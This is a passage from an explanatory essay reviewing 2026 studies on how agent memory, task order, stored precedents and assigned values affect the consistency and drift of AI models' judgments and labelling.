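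The instructions for writing the lesson also affected the rate of bad choices. The original instructions, which Nakayashiki took from an existing memory system, told the model to write recovery procedures after a failure. When he added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. A single instruction for both successes and failures, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1 per cent.

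That last change would be easy to copy in a repository. If a form asks labellers what principle a case establishes, they will supply one for every case, including cases that don't need one. Letting them answer "none" might prevent some unnecessary rules. Complaints about chatbots could have the same effect as the chance failures. If a reasonable answer upsets one user, a labeller might write a rule against similar answers, while the many satisfied users leave no record. But Nakayashiki tested one lesson that a model read once, so the study can't show whether such rules would accumulate.

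### The same tasks in a different order

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, came closer to testing path dependence directly. They gave agents running on GPT-5-mini long lists of tasks to carry out on websites, in different orders. One of the memory systems they tested, ReasoningBank, writes general lessons from successes and failures and looks up the relevant ones later.

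ReasoningBank raised the average success rate on one benchmark by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, although this gain was not statistically significant. When the tasks came in random orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The usual order happened to put many of the easier tasks first, so the agent may have learned sound lessons before it reached the hard ones.

The agents also varied more from run to run when they had a memory. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times with the tasks in the same order, and results varied more with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Three runs are too few to measure variation precisely, but the pattern fits the idea that small early differences lead the agent to write different lessons, which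 then affect later tasks.

Some of the lessons were plausible but useless. The agents could only use a web browser, but the model that wrote the lessons lacked this information and often recommended other tools. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31 per cent of the loss from random ordering, so most of the loss remained unexplained.

Task order doesn't always do this much harm. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested a system that saves time by predicting what will happen next in an agent's task. On simulated housework, its predictions with memory were 38.0 per cent accurate when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4 per cent accurate when the order was random. Without memory, changing the order moved accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of the six benchmarks. The best memory setting still beat no memory in every order tested.

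Changing the order of cases is an especially good test for value judgments, because a developer can count how often the final labels disagree without knowing which are right. The agents' results also suggest starting with clear cases, though these won't help much if later labellers apply them to requests that are only superficially similar.

### Moral choices and assigned values

A few experiments deal with values directly. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tests whether a person's unrelated past behaviour changes the moral choices that a language model makes for that person. In one example, the model acts as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before choosing, the model reads about something good, neutral or bad that Alex once did.

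The past behaviour had no bearing on who owned the money, but histories like these systematically changed the models' choices, depending on how good or bad the behaviour was. The histories came from a collection of everyday actions that people had rated, so the models were not reusing their own decisions. The result still suggests that irrelevant features of a stored case can affect a moral judgment. Listing the relevant facts for each case, as the legal experts did for the University of Washington repository, might reduce this effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

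*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave language models an ethical stance to follow, asked them to judge scenarios that differed only slightly, and found that they did not stay consistent with their earlier answers. Consulting a stored answer could make the models more consistent, but the first answer would then partly depend on which version of the scenario happened to come up first.

Repeated interaction doesn't necessarily make values drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), AI agents received value profiles based on an international survey of people's values, then held discussions with one another. The agents often failed to express their assigned values from the start, but the values they did express changed comparatively little afterwards. The AI model that rated these values agreed only moderately with human raters, so it could have missed some changes.

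Discussions differ from a repository, but this result suggests a risk in checking only whether labels change between rounds. If the first labels are already far from the anchor text, a developer who does this will find a stable repository and may wrongly conclude that it is faithful to the text.

### Comparing an old store with new readers

*Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a collection of 148,000 sessions in which an AI assistant helped engineers write software. Simple rules and AI models had labelled the sessions by subject, and the labels helped decide what went into the training data for the next model. To compare the stored labels with fresh judgments, the researchers had two current AI models independently label 500 of the sessions under the old categories.

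The two models agreed on 376 of the 500 sessions, but their shared label matched the stored label in only 101 of those, or about 27 per cent. This comparison resembles the test for drift that compares two careful readers with each other and then with the existing decisions. The models disagreed with each other far too rarely to explain how often their labels differed from the stored ones.

But precedent probably contributed little to the gap. The team attributes it to changes in the models, their instructions and the categories, and does not describe labellers looking up earlier labels. Smaller models had also labelled some of the sessions, so part of the store may have been wrong from the start. To measure how much of such a gap comes from reusing old decisions, a developer would need to compare the store with a second one that the same labellers had built without seeing earlier labels.
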